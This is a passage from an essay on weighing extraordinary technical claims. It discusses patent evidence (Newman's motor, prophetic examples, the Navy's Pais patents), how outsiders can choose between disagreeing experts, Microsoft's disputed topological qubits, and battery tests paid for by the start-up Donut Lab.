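Enablement is a stricter test when the claims are broad. The drug company Amgen had patented all antibodies that block PCSK9, a protein involved in controlling cholesterol, by binding to certain parts of it. It identified 26 of them by their chemical structure, but the claims covered millions. In 2023 the Supreme Court held the claims invalid, because "the more one claims, the more one must enable". Amgen's 26 antibodies did what it had said they did, so a company can lose a patent even though its invention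 works. Conversely, Hwang received a patent for a technique whose published results were false.

### Newman's energy machine

In August 1980, Joseph Newman, an inventor from Lucedale, Mississippi, applied for a patent on an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input", a title that alone gave an examiner reason to doubt the invention. It was a battery-powered motor with a heavy rotating magnet and a coil of copper wire, up to 55 miles long in one version. Newman said the extra energy came from "gyroscopic particles" in the machine's atoms, which converted a little of its mass into energy.

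According to *Newman v. Quigg* (1988), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the patent office's appeal board agreed that a skilled worker could build Newman's motor. The board did not accept that the motor could be more than 100% efficient, because it could then run forever on part of its own output. Once the examiner had pointed out the conflict with established science, Newman had to show either that there was no conflict or that the science was wrong.

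Newman sued, and the judge asked a special master, an outside lawyer or expert appointed to study a case, to review the evidence. The master saw reports of several tests, at universities and elsewhere, in which the machine seemed to produce more electrical energy than its batteries supplied. J. Rabinow of the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the government's measurement laboratory, said in an affidavit that he thought the result impossible. According to the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the master was sceptical of Newman's theory but called the evidence for his prototype "overwhelming" because nobody had produced measurements that contradicted it.

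The case then went back to the patent office, and after several more disputes the courts had Newman deliver a machine to NBS. Hebner, Stenbakken and Hillhouse (1986), in *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device*, explain that its power was hard to measure because the current came in sharp pulses, with peaks up to about ten times the effective average, which many instruments misread. Such errors could explain the earlier positive results, though nobody showed that they did. The NBS team measured the input power with two different meters and the output power by three different methods, and checked that power was flowing out of the batteries and not back into them.

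The machine never produced more power than it used. The court counted 77 measurements, with efficiencies from 27% to 77%. Some known errors favoured Newman. The filter on the input meters made the machine's consumption look about 3% too low, and the circuit that gave the 77% figure overstated the output. The corrected figure was 67%, give or take 6 percentage points.

At the trial, Newman's main witness, the physicist Roger Hastings, said that much of the output was in high-frequency spikes of current, which might be recharging the batteries. NBS had filtered those spikes out, but it had also measured the input power above 8,000 cycles per second and found that it was less than 3% of the power below that frequency. Newman's side also complained that NBS had connected the machine to earth, although Newman had done the same when he set it up in the laboratory. Newman had not objected to the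 test plan beforehand, and when Robert Hebner asked him where to measure the output, his lawyer advised him not to answer.

NBS did not, however, measure how long the batteries lasted. Three witnesses, two of whom had invested with Newman, said that worn-out batteries seemed to revive when connected to his motor. The judge thought this showed at most that the motor ran for a long time on dry cells, and Newman had not applied for a patent on that. If the machine put out more energy than it took in, Newman could have disconnected the batteries and let it run on its own output, but the judge recorded no such demonstration.

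The judge ruled against Newman on both utility and enablement, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the decision in July 1989, almost nine years after he applied. The case took that long partly because Newman fought so hard and partly because the patent office had no measurements of its own until 1986. Most applicants never face such scrutiny. Newman did because he put the impossible part in his title. If he had claimed only a motor with an unusually long coil, the board would have had no reason to doubt that it ran.

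### Experiments that nobody has done

A patent applicant can describe an experiment without doing it and give predicted results. US rules allow these "prophetic examples" as long as the drafter does not write them in the past tense. Phrases such as "was heated" or "was measured" may describe only work that somebody has carried out.

*Science Fiction* (Freilich and Ouellette, 2019) reprints an example from a real patent in which a 46-year-old woman with arthritic shoulder pain receives an injection of botulinum toxin. Her pain is much better within a week, and the relief lasts for two to six months. The example looks like a case report, but it is written in the present tense, which patents use for hypothetical experiments, so the woman probably never existed. Another patent describes a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer whose tumour is smaller after he takes a plant extract for three years.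 Freilich notes that real experiments have found the substance extremely toxic.

Freilich used the tense rule to estimate how common prophetic examples are. She sorted 12.3 million examples by tense, drawn from about 2.2 million US patents and applications in chemistry and biology published between 1976 and 2017. At least 17% of the examples were prophetic, and at least 24% of the patents with examples contained a prophetic one.

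Tense is an imperfect guide to whether an experiment was done. The count misses imaginary experiments that drafters describe in the past tense, against the rule, which is why Freilich can call 17% a minimum. But some drafters may describe real work in the present tense, especially in translation. One example that Freilich and Ouellette reprint, a chemical synthesis, gives a yield of 1.8 grams and a melting point of 183 to 184 °C. Chemists can rarely predict a melting point that closely, so somebody may well have measured it.

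Scientists who read patents often miss the distinction between actual results and "prophetic" examples, which describe predicted ones. Freilich took 100 random patents that contained only prophetic examples and that a scientific article or book had cited for a specific point. In 99 cases the citation did not make clear that the result was a prediction. One article reported that a reaction "has been carried out" when the patent only predicted it. This sample can't be used to estimate how many readers are misled, because a scientist who recognised a prediction would have had less reason to cite it. But a predicted result can enter the scientific literature as a fact, so a citation to a patent is weak support for an experimental claim.

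Freilich and Ouellette also interviewed 26 lawyers and agents who draft chemistry and biology patents. Those who used prophetic examples said there was often no time or money to test every variation before the filing deadline. An inventor who has made one protein may expect it to work with a few of its building blocks swapped, and describing these variants helps extend the patent to them and keeps competitors away. Several drafters also said such examples could show a technology's promise to investors, who might not be able to tell them from real experiments. Yet they agreed that a patent with clearly labelled predictions would be just as strong. Drafters who avoided prophetic examples pointed out that an incorrect example creates a legal risk.

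Freilich's data do not support defending prophetic examples on the grounds that early patents can help small firms raise money before they can afford experiments. Small companies used prophetic examples less than large ones, and patents with more of them were narrower and less valuable. Owners frequently abandoned patents that contained them. These are averages, and a prophetic example alongside several real ones is only weak evidence against an invention.

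Patent offices in Europe, Canada, Japan and China treat prophetic examples with more scepticism. But applicants often file the same text in several countries, and a translator can easily lose the verb tense that marks an experiment as hypothetical.

Fitch Even's *USPTO Issues Guidance on Prophetic Examples* explains that a July 2021 USPTO notice asks applicants to distinguish clearly between experiments they have done and experiments they predict. The National Law Review adds that an examiner may reject an application that leaves reasonable doubt about whether its results are real. Describing an imaginary experiment in the past tense can also expose the owner to a charge of inequitable conduct, which can make a patent unenforceable. However, the current manual still relies on tense to separate real experiments from predicted ones, and the notice did not change the millions of patents already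 published.

### The Navy's patents

Salvatore Pais was an engineer at the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division (NAWCAD). His patents describe, among other things, a craft that could fly and travel under water by reducing its own inertia, and a generator of very intense electromagnetic fields. The Navy also applied for a patent on a wire that would superconduct at room temperature when it vibrated while carrying pulses of current. Much of this depended on what he called the "Pais Effect", in which electrically charged matter would produce extraordinarily strong fields by spinning or vibrating rapidly.

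The War Zone's *The Navy Finally Speaks Up About Its Bizarre "UFO Patent" Experiments* reports that senior Navy scientists told patent examiners that the inventions were operable and that China was making advances in similar research. Examiners can't easily reject such an assurance, because the USPTO requires them to accept a qualified expert's opinion if nobody questions the facts behind it. Every physicist The War Zone consulted over almost two years said the claimed effect had no scientific basis.

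NAWCAD tested the field generator from October 2016 to September 2019 at a cost of $508,000. Salaries accounted for $462,000, leaving $46,000 for equipment, preparation, testing and assessment. When the tests ended, NAWCAD concluded that the Pais Effect "could not be proven". It did no further research, and no other government or civilian organisation took over the project. Two months later, Pais wrote to The War Zone that his work would "be proven correct one fine day".

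The tests were modest, and their failure does not disprove the effect, which a better-equipped experiment might in principle find. But the testers had good reason to hope for success, since their own organisation owned the patents and its scientists had vouched for them. Their failure is therefore more informative than a hostile critic's would be. It also shows that the Navy scientists' assurance of operability was worth little, since it cannot have rested on a successful demonstration of the effect at NAWCAD. The failed tests did not cancel the patents, and a reader who finds one today will see no mention of the tests in its text.

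### How far a patent should move the odds

The likelihood ratio of a granted patent measures how much more often inventors of working devices obtain one than inventors of failed devices. Suppose 60% of inventors who announce a working device get a patent on it, compared with 40% of those who announce a device that doesn't work. The ratio is then 1.5. These figures are guesses, but patent rules make a much higher ratio unlikely. Inventors of working devices have real data to put in their applications and are more likely to find money for lawyers, but a failed device is only a small disadvantage at the patent office because examiners presume that applicants are telling the truth.

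The rule of succession gave a prior of 1 in 22 for the inventor's wire, or odds of 1 to 21. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the patent raises the odds to 1 to 14, so the claim's probability goes from 4.5% to just under 7%. A prior of 1 in 2,000 would rise to about 1 in 1,300. If the earlier announcements in the reference class also came with patents, even this small increase counts the patent twice. The LK-99 team, for example, had filed patent applications.

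A patent deserves more weight if its claims openly contradict accepted science and the examiner demanded proof. If half of the working inventions of that kind would be granted patents and only 5% of the failures, a working invention would be 10 times as likely as a failure to get one. Such patents are rare, though, because the inventor can usually reword the claims to leave out the contradiction. An expert's assurance can also take the place of a demonstration, as the Pais patents show. Before using a ratio as high as 10, a reader should check that the claims include the extraordinary part and that the examiner saw measurements.

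A refusal because the device appears not to work is much more informative than a grant. Examiners have to overcome a presumption in the applicant's favour to refuse on that ground, so they will rarely do so for a device that works. Refusals on other grounds are poor evidence either way, since an examiner may reject a working device because someone else had already described it.

### Better signs around a patent

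Some of the facts surrounding a patent are better evidence that the invention works than the grant itself. The most direct are working examples with data, especially if they include the number of samples, the instruments, the spread of the results and a comparison with something that lacks the invention. These examples are still the applicant's own account, which can be false, as Hwang's case shows, but a dishonest applicant has to lie about specific facts that others can later check.

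Another clue is whether the owner has kept the patent in force. In the US, this requires paying rising fees about three and a half, seven and a half and eleven and a half years after the grant. Payment shows that somebody still thinks the patent is worth having, but the fees are small for a large company, and an inventor who believes in a failed machine will pay them too. An owner who stops paying may have run out of money or may have learned that the invention doesn't work.

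A licence is better evidence that an invention works if the licensee is independent, has examined the device and pays royalties on products it sells, because those products have customers who can complain. A licence to the inventor's own company is no evidence, and a large company may pay a small sum upfront for an invention that probably won't work, or to avoid a lawsuit.

A patent can survive a legal challenge without anyone asking whether the invention works. In an inter partes review, a common procedure at the patent office, a challenger can argue only that earlier patents or publications made the invention old or obvious. A court case is far more useful if the other side attacked operability or enablement and both sides presented measurements. A lawsuit itself is sometimes a good sign, because companies seldom spend millions fighting over a technology that no one can use.

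### Reading a patent for what somebody did

The first thing to check is the number at the top of the document, which shows whether the patent was granted. In the United States, a number ending in A1 normally marks a published application, while B1 or B2 marks a granted patent. The patent office publishes most applications after 18 months whether or not an examiner has looked at them, so "patent pending" or a published application is almost no evidence that the invention works (its likelihood ratio is very close to 1).

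The next part to read is the claims at the end, because they alone define what the owner has a right to. The title, summary and drawings may describe far more. The inventor of the wire might write a summary about loss-free power lines but a first claim to "a wire comprising a metal core and a ceramic coating". He would then have a patent on a coated wire, and the examiner may never have considered whether it superconducts.

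The reader can then check the verb tense in each example. "The wire is held at 20 °C and its resistance falls to zero" describes a prediction. "The wire was held at 20 °C and its resistance was below one millionth of an ohm" is a report of a measurement, and the reader can ask who made it and with what. Wide ranges also hint at a prediction. The woman with the painful shoulder received "between about 50 units and 200 units" of toxin, whereas a real patient would have received one dose.

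On the patent office's website, anyone can read the correspondence between the applicant and the examiner for most published US applications. It shows whether the examiner questioned whether the invention works and what the applicant sent in reply. Resistance curves from an independent laboratory are evidence to weigh, but a letter from a colleague who was sure the wire would work shows only what the colleague believed.

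## How can an outsider choose between experts who disagree?

Two people with doctorates support the inventor of the wire, and three specialists doubt him. An investor who doesn't know enough physics to say who is right still has to decide whom to believe. Goldman called this the novice/two-expert problem in *Experts* (2001).

The philosopher Hardwig thought a layman's trust in an expert had to be blind. Goldman, another philosopher, replied that a layman who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have his own reasons to think they are good. He compared the layman to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is.

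Goldman listed five sources of evidence that an outsider can use to choose between experts: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He did not claim that this evidence always settles the matter, and he called his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### Arguments the outsider cannot follow

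An outsider usually cannot judge an expert's technical statements, which Goldman calls esoteric, but can sometimes judge how the debate went. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He is warier of quick and smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those without knowing much.

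Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that even the better sign, how well each side answers objections, is nearly useless in a long-running dispute. The participants have learned to answer the usual objections, whether or not they are right. He expects a well-prepared debater to do better in a debate than a genuine expert with no debating skill.

Written exchanges are a little more useful to an outsider than live debates, because they remove the advantage of speed and let the reader look for an objection that one side keeps avoiding. Outsiders can also check some of the statements each side makes. If an inventor says a journal has confirmed his result, anyone can read the journal's article to see whether it did.

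### Counting experts

Goldman argues that an outsider shouldn't automatically side with the majority, even when almost every expert agrees, because the experts may have taken their opinions from one another. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A listener learns no more from asking a hundred followers than from asking the guru.

He made the point with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y mean that two particular experts believe it. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is

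P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The first bracket is the evidence from expert X alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. If Y always repeats X, he agrees with X whether the claim is true or false, so the second bracket is 1 divided by 1 and he adds nothing. The same holds if Y copies X only 40% of the time, as long as he is no more likely to do so when X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This can happen if he did his own experiment, or if he checked X's reasoning and would probably have noticed a serious mistake.

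One philosopher replied in 2006 that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and gave a qualified defence of counting the experts on each side. The reply is easiest to see when people choose whom to follow. Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or poor, and right 50% of the time. The source's endorsement of a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Now suppose that a given person would follow a good source with probability 60% and a poor one with probability 20%. Learning that he follows this source raises the ratio to 4, even though he copies all its beliefs, because his choice is evidence that the source is good. A second follower who chose independently raises it to about 6. More followers can't raise it past 9, the ratio for a source known to be good. Followers who joined because the source was already popular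 add less.

Agreement among experts who partly relied on each other can be evidence, but its strength depends on what each of them did. Suppose ten experts say a claim is true and three say it is false, and the listener starts at even odds. One of the ten studied the question, and the other nine drew on his work. The three dissenters each checked separately. A separate check is right 80% of the time, so it has a likelihood ratio of 4, and the three dissenters together multiply the odds against the claim by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The table shows how the probability of the claim depends on what the other nine did.

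| What the other nine did | Likelihood ratio from the nine | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the first expert's view | 1 | 6% |
| Read his work lightly (95% would agree if he were right, 80% if he were wrong) | 4.7 | 23% |
| Read his work critically (95% would agree if he were right, 60% if he were wrong) | 63 | 80% |
| Checked separately | 262,144 | 99.99% |

The middle rows assume that the nine readers miss mistakes independently. If a flaw is hard for everyone to see, all nine will tend to miss it, and the true figures will be lower.

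An outsider can often find out roughly how independent the experts are by checking whether they cite the same data, work for the same employer or trained in the same group, and by asking each one what they examined themselves. If an inventor's two supporters only read his paper, they add little to it. If one of three doubters measured a copy of his wire and the other two read her report, their views should count as closer to one and a half independent opinions than to three.

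Levy objects that scientists cannot avoid relying on each other. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and most papers have several authors who cannot repeat one another's work. So judging whether experts in a field defer to each other too much takes knowledge of that field. Laypeople may also mistake ordinary deference for corruption, and climate contrarians exploit this by accusing climate scientists of groupthink. This is a good reason not to reject a consensus just because the experts behind it trust each other. But an outsider can notice that ten statements rest on one measurement without knowing exactly how much the experts rely on each other.

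### Appraisals and interests

Goldman treats a doctorate or professional licence as a kind of agreement, because established experts award it to people who have mastered what they regard as the field's basic facts and methods. Credentials help an outsider tell experts from amateurs, but they are little help in a long-running dispute, because by then both sides have them. Levy gives the example of Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who lent his name to campaigns that spread doubt about scientific findings. Asking another authority to rate the experts can leave the outsider with the same problem, because he then has to choose that authority.

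Evidence about experts' interests is easier to find. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Among reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The figures don't show how much of the gap was due to bias, because companies may also choose to study their more promising drugs. Either way, an expert deserves extra attention when her conclusion harms her income or standing, as with the Navy engineers who reported that the Pais Effect could not be proven.

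Both sides in a dispute usually have something to gain. Mainstream scientists want grants and prestige, as climate contrarians point out, and Levy doubts that a novice can weigh those motives against an oil company's money. The influence of money can also be hard to see. The tobacco industry paid for sound research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, which misled people without anyone having to lie. Goldman adds that a whole discipline may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, in which case agreement among its members would hide the exaggeration.

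### Track records

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say that there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether she was right. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, an outsider can infer that she knows something he doesn't. The record is especially convincing when there were many possible answers, since guesses would rarely have been right.

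Many expert judgements never become obvious in this way. Levy points out that a driver can tell whether his new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Even experts can disagree about how a past prediction turned out. Researchers estimate that the 2008 recession led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, yet other evidence suggests that mortality from all causes tends to fall in a recession. An outsider cannot judge economists' track records on a question like that.

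In *Track Records*, Huang found a further problem that remains even if everyone can see perfect records. She simulated scientists who try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing among six possible values. Each round, they toss the coin once and update their beliefs with some random error. Everyone can see how well the others have predicted past tosses. In one version, the scientists judge each other's records but form beliefs only from their own tosses. In another, they also adopt, to varying degrees, the average opinion of the people with the best records. Scientists who listened to the top performers ended up with less accurate beliefs, and the community became worse at recognising its most accurate members, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few.

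The simulation is simple, and the scientists in it hear conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them, so it can't show how often this happens in real fields. But it gives a reason to prefer track records that people built through their own judgment. If nine out of ten forecasters copied the best-known one, only the one they copied deserves credit for a correct forecast.

### Should outsiders stop trying?

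Levy concludes that philosophers should abandon the novice/two-expert problem. He argues that applying any of Goldman's tests properly takes expertise the novice lacks. He compares a novice who applies them to an expert who pronounces on another specialty, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. In his view, people use credentials and consensus only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a climate scientist from one of them, while someone who distrusts them will trust a contrarian endorsed by institutions he prefers, and both use the tests with equal care. Levy would rather change people's surroundings so that reliable sources are more prominent than charlatans. He compares this to the way buyers came to rely on trade associations and regulation once they no longer knew the sellers.

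His argument is strongest against the hope that a checklist will help someone who already trusts the wrong people, and less convincing as a general verdict. He writes that if a record is easy to read, the dispute will usually be over already, but new disputes start all the time, and many outsiders encounter them before anyone has read the record. The tests also don't have to settle a question to be worth using, since a sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 is useful to an investor even if it leaves him unsure. An investor can also notice that a press release contradicts the paper it cites without judging anything outside his own expertise.

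Another answer is to defer more. On this view, a person should identify the relevant groups of experts, estimate what they would agree on if they pooled their knowledge well, and believe that. He should give his own impression of the arguments no more weight than that of anyone else equally well informed. The reason is that a reader who finds an apparent mistake in a physics textbook, for example, has more likely misunderstood it than found a real error.

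The difficulty is deciding who the relevant experts are. Most philosophers are atheists, while philosophers of religion, in the United States at least, tend to believe in God. The specialists have thought about the question most, but believers may also be more likely to choose the specialty. Anyone who wants a particular answer can adjust how much weight he gives each group until he gets it. Widespread deference also leaves fewer of the independent judgements that make a consensus informative. A person can avoid much of that harm by telling others the view he held before deferring, and then acting on the consensus. For the wire, deferring means believing the specialists on superconductivity, and the five sources of evidence still help identify them.

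### What the disagreement is about

Experts may disagree less than they seem to. They can disagree about whether a measurement is right, which theory explains it, what the claim means, or how much it matters. An outsider can ask both sides what result they expect from a particular experiment. If they predict different results, the experiment can help settle the dispute. If they predict the same result, they are arguing about words or importance, and a better instrument won't help.

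In the LK-99 case, physicists could accept the Korean team's measurement of a sharp drop in resistance and still attribute it to copper sulfide. That dispute was about theory, and repeated tests could resolve it. No measurement could settle the dispute over Mochizuki's proof, where the two sides could not agree on whether the critics had restated the argument fairly. Levy describes economists who accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harms of COVID lockdowns. The two groups disagreed partly about data and partly about which harms to count, so tallying the experts on each side would mix the two questions.

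The outsider should check who works on the point at issue. An expert on how viruses evolve may know little about whether a lockdown's benefits exceed its costs. Job titles are only a rough guide. Climate science draws heavily on physics, for example, but a physicist who doubts it may or may not have the relevant training. A better guide is whether the dissenter has published on the kind of measurement in dispute. People from outside a field sometimes correct it, but a dissenter who says the whole field is wrong ought to be able to point to the field's record of failures.

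### Microsoft's topological qubits

Experts disagree about Microsoft's attempt to build a quantum computer. Quantum computers store information in qubits, the quantum version of bits, and slight disturbances can corrupt it. In theory, electrons in a very cold superconducting wire can act together as Majorana quasiparticles, one at each end. The pair would store information in its parity, meaning whether the number of electrons is even or odd. Because neither end holds the information alone, a local disturbance should not easily corrupt it. Physicists call a qubit with this protection "topological".

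In 2018 a team in Delft that included Microsoft researchers reported in *Nature* that the electrical conductance of a tiny wire had reached the exact value that theory predicts for a Majorana. The physicists Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik obtained more of the data and found that the paper had left out measurements that didn't fit. The team retracted the paper in 2021. According to *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* (Howlett, 2026), outside experts had pointed out that imperfections in the material could have produced the data.

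In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called "the world's first quantum processor powered by topological qubits". At the same time, *Nature* published *Interferometric Single-Shot Parity Measurement in an InAs-Al Hybrid Device*, by Aghaee, Alcaraz Ramirez and colleagues at Microsoft. The researchers reported that they could read the parity of a device in a single measurement, but acknowledged that this did not by itself show that the states they had measured were topological. In the review file published with the paper, *Nature*'s editors wrote that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes", the quasiparticles at the ends of the wire. They had accepted the paper because its device design might one day help to test for them.

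Microsoft answered that it had collected newer data since submitting the paper. Some of it appeared in *Distinct Lifetimes for XX and ZZ Loop Measurements* (July 2025). The team had built a device with two parallel wires, designed to hold four Majoranas, and made the two kinds of measurement that a qubit of this design needs. In one, the parity lasted 12.4 milliseconds on average before it switched. In the other, it lasted only 14.5 microseconds, and the team estimated that this measurement was wrong 16% of the time.

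Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, challenged an earlier step in Microsoft's argument. Microsoft's interpretation of the parity reading holds only if the wire has a superconducting gap, a minimum energy that keeps stray electrons from disturbing it. Microsoft used its own test, the topological gap protocol, to show that the gap was there. Legg (2025), in *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices"*, argued that the protocol could give either result, gap or no gap, for the regions where the team had read the parity. If so, passing the test is weak evidence of a gap.

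*Nature* published Legg's critique on 24 June 2026 with a reply in which Microsoft maintained that its measurements justified the claim. In *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, Howlett (2026) reports that Legg thinks the supposed qubit may be only noise. Frolov said the 2025 paper probably needed to be retracted. Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, said the company stood by its results and that *Nature* had accepted its "thorough rebuttal".

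Three weeks earlier Microsoft had announced Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminium as the superconductor. *The Majorana 2 quantum processor* reports qubit lifetimes of more than 20 seconds, compared with 1 to 12 milliseconds for Majorana 1. The shorter of the two lifetimes from July 2025 was 14.5 microseconds, far below that range, so a reader should ask which of the two measurements the new figure describes. A long lifetime also doesn't settle the dispute, because parity can be stable in an ordinary superconducting device without any Majoranas. The company now aims to have a practical quantum computer by 2029.

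An outsider can learn something from each of Goldman's sources here, but least from the technical arguments. Microsoft and Legg have answered each other in a leading journal, and few people can judge whose reading of the gap data is better. An outsider needs no physics, however, to see that the February 2025 announcement conflicts with the review file. That conflict is strong evidence that Microsoft announced more than the paper supported. It is weaker evidence that the devices don't work, because a company can have good results it hasn't published.

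The 2025 paper lists dozens of authors, so Microsoft has more experts on its side. But they worked for or with one company on the same devices and relied on the same gap test, so they are close to a single source on the disputed point. Legg and Frolov work at different universities and both study this kind of device, so the dispute is within their expertise, but they are not fully independent because critics in a small field read each other's work.

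In February 2026, a group in Delft, outside Microsoft, announced its own real-time parity reading (QuTech, 2026). Francesco Zatelli, one of the researchers, called it the measurement that protected qubits "have been missing". His remark suggests he did not think Microsoft had supplied that measurement a year earlier, although he had his own result to promote. The Delft result makes it more credible that such qubits can be built, but it provides little evidence about Microsoft's chips.

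Microsoft's best evidence is an appraisal by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which moved the company into the final phase of a programme that evaluates plans for useful quantum computers. Nayak says it did so after independent experts had examined both public and proprietary results. That should raise an outsider's confidence somewhat, because DARPA has seen data that the critics have not. But DARPA's *Stage B Selection* describes the purpose of the final phase as verification and validation, so a company enters it before the main test. PostQuantum, a specialist site, adds that Microsoft entered the final phase from an earlier programme, while most competitors had to start at the first phase. DARPA also says that every participant might fail. And it is assessing whether a company can build a useful machine, not whether the 2025 devices contained Majoranas.

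Microsoft has more reason to be biased than its critics do, because it is competing for customers and staff, though a critic who has called for a retraction also has a reputation to protect. Their track records are more informative. Microsoft's side has had to retract a paper on this subject, and Frolov was right about that paper. An outsider can verify both facts without understanding the physics, but they don't settle the new case, because the devices and many of the people are different.

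The two sides are also arguing partly about words. A company can call its device a topological qubit because it designed it to be one, while a physicist withholds the name until the device is shown to behave like one. PostQuantum recommends separating what a company has announced from what it has demonstrated in peer review, then asking who is convinced and what would convince the rest. QuTech lists what its own device has yet to show. The next step is coherence, meaning that the device keeps a quantum state intact long enough to use. Researchers would then test fusion and braiding by bringing Majoranas together or moving them around one another and checking for behaviour that ordinary particles don't show. If Microsoft published a successful braiding experiment and another laboratory repeated it, the critics would have little left to dispute.

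On the evidence up to late 2026, an outsider can be confident that the 2025 announcement went beyond what Microsoft had published. An outsider should treat the existence of Microsoft's topological qubits as unproven, but has much less reason to be sure that they don't exist. *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Microsoft agreed to give DARPA on-site access to its latest hardware as it opened a research centre in Maryland. A published verdict from DARPA's evaluators would be better evidence than another exchange of letters, especially if they chose the measurements themselves.

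## What does a test paid for by the claimant show?

Few claimants let an outside evaluator choose the measurements. Usually they commission a test, meaning they pay the laboratory, supply the sample or decide what to measure. This isn't improper, since a start-up that wants a measurement has to pay somebody for it. A national laboratory would also risk far more than one customer's fee by reporting a false number. The number is therefore usually right, but it can be hard to work out what it shows about the claim.

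Suppose the inventor of the wire pays a good laboratory to measure how much weight it can bear. The laboratory correctly reports that it can bear 40 kilograms, and the inventor announces that independent experts have tested his superconductor. Even when a measurement is sound, a reader can learn from it only the answer to the question the customer chose.

### What the customer decides

The company paying for a test usually supplies the sample. If it has made a hundred battery cells by hand, it can send the best one, and the laboratory cannot tell how the other 99 perform, or even whether the company made the cell it sent. The company also chooses what the laboratory measures, so it can order tests of its easy claims and leave out the hard ones. The test conditions matter too, because most devices perform better when run gently.

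A company that pays for a test often also decides whether to publish the result. Suppose a worthless product passes a certain test 20% of the time, through luck or lenient settings, and a sound one always passes. A single pass then multiplies the odds that the product is sound by 5. If the company commissions five such tests and publishes only a pass, a worthless product will pass at least one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), so the published pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can't tell which figure applies.

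Finally, the sample tested in the laboratory may not be the same as the product on sale. All of these choices mattered in the case of Donut Lab, a Finnish start-up that spent much of 2026 publishing laboratory reports on its battery.

### The January claims

At the CES technology show in January 2026, Donut Lab announced what it called the first all-solid-state battery. In an ordinary lithium-ion battery, charged lithium atoms travel between two electrodes through a liquid. A solid-state battery replaces the liquid with a solid, which in theory lets it store more energy.

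Donut Lab claimed an energy density of 400 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg). At that density, a one-kilogram battery could run a 100-watt bulb for four hours. *Is Donut Lab's Solid State Battery Legit?* (2026) puts the lithium-ion batteries now in production at 175 to 250 Wh/kg. The company also claimed that its battery charges in five minutes and lasts 100,000 cycles, or full charges and discharges. At one cycle a day, that would take 274 years.

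Donut Lab's boldest claim was that its battery was "ready to power up production vehicles now", as quoted in Engadget's *What's going on with Donut Lab's so-called super battery?*. Verge Motorcycles would put it in a motorcycle and start shipping in the first quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two companies had offered no evidence and had said the proof would come when customers received their $30,000 motorcycles by the end of March.

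The claim had a low prior probability. Scientific American noted that QuantumScape, a Californian company, has worked on solid-state batteries for 15 years and run up a deficit of more than $3.9 billion. Established manufacturers such as Toyota were aiming for 2027 or later.

### The first VTT reports

Donut Lab hired VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre, and the first results appeared in February. In *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 Charge Performance Test*, Haavisto and Hentunen (2026) tested one cell, called V1, "following the customer's test plan". They wrote that the customer had identified it as a solid-state cell, but did not vouch for that themselves.

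A charging current of 1C would fill the cell in an hour, and 11C would fill it in about five and a half minutes. VTT charged the cell at 11C three times. It reached 80% in 267 to 293 seconds, so the claim of five-minute charging held for 80% of a charge. The two runs that VTT completed without a break took 438 and 477 seconds to reach 100%.

The cell needed good cooling. Between two metal heat sinks, its surface peaked at 63 °C. On a single heat sink, it reached the 90 °C safety limit and VTT stopped the run, which also had the fastest time to 80%. When VTT strapped the cell more tightly to the heat sink and repeated the test, the surface peaked at 89 °C. A motorcycle maker would have to cool a whole pack of such cells.

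VTT gave neither the weight nor the size of the cell, so nobody could calculate its energy density. Electrek's *Donut Lab solid-state battery survives 100°C discharge in second independent test* calculated that the cell, which nominally held 94 watt-hours, would have had to weigh about 235 grams to reach 400 Wh/kg. Electronic Design's *VTT Report on Donut Lab's Solid-State Battery is a Nothingburger* judged the cell indistinguishable from an ordinary lithium-ion cell with a nickel-rich electrode. The fast charge was real, but it did little to show whether the cell was solid-state or ordinary lithium-ion.

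In a later report, a V1 cell delivered more charge at 80 °C and 100 °C than at room temperature. Electrek took this as consistent with a solid electrolyte, but ordinary cells also tend to deliver more when warm because ions move faster. After the 100 °C run, VTT found that the cell's pouch had lost its vacuum, a sign that something inside may have given off gas. Another cell kept 97.7% of its charge over ten idle days, according to Electrek's *Donut Lab solid-state battery retains 97.7% charge after 10 days*. VTT then cycled the damaged cell at 5C, and Donut Lab presented the result as proof of safety in *Latest Donut Battery test demonstrates safety of the battery cell*.

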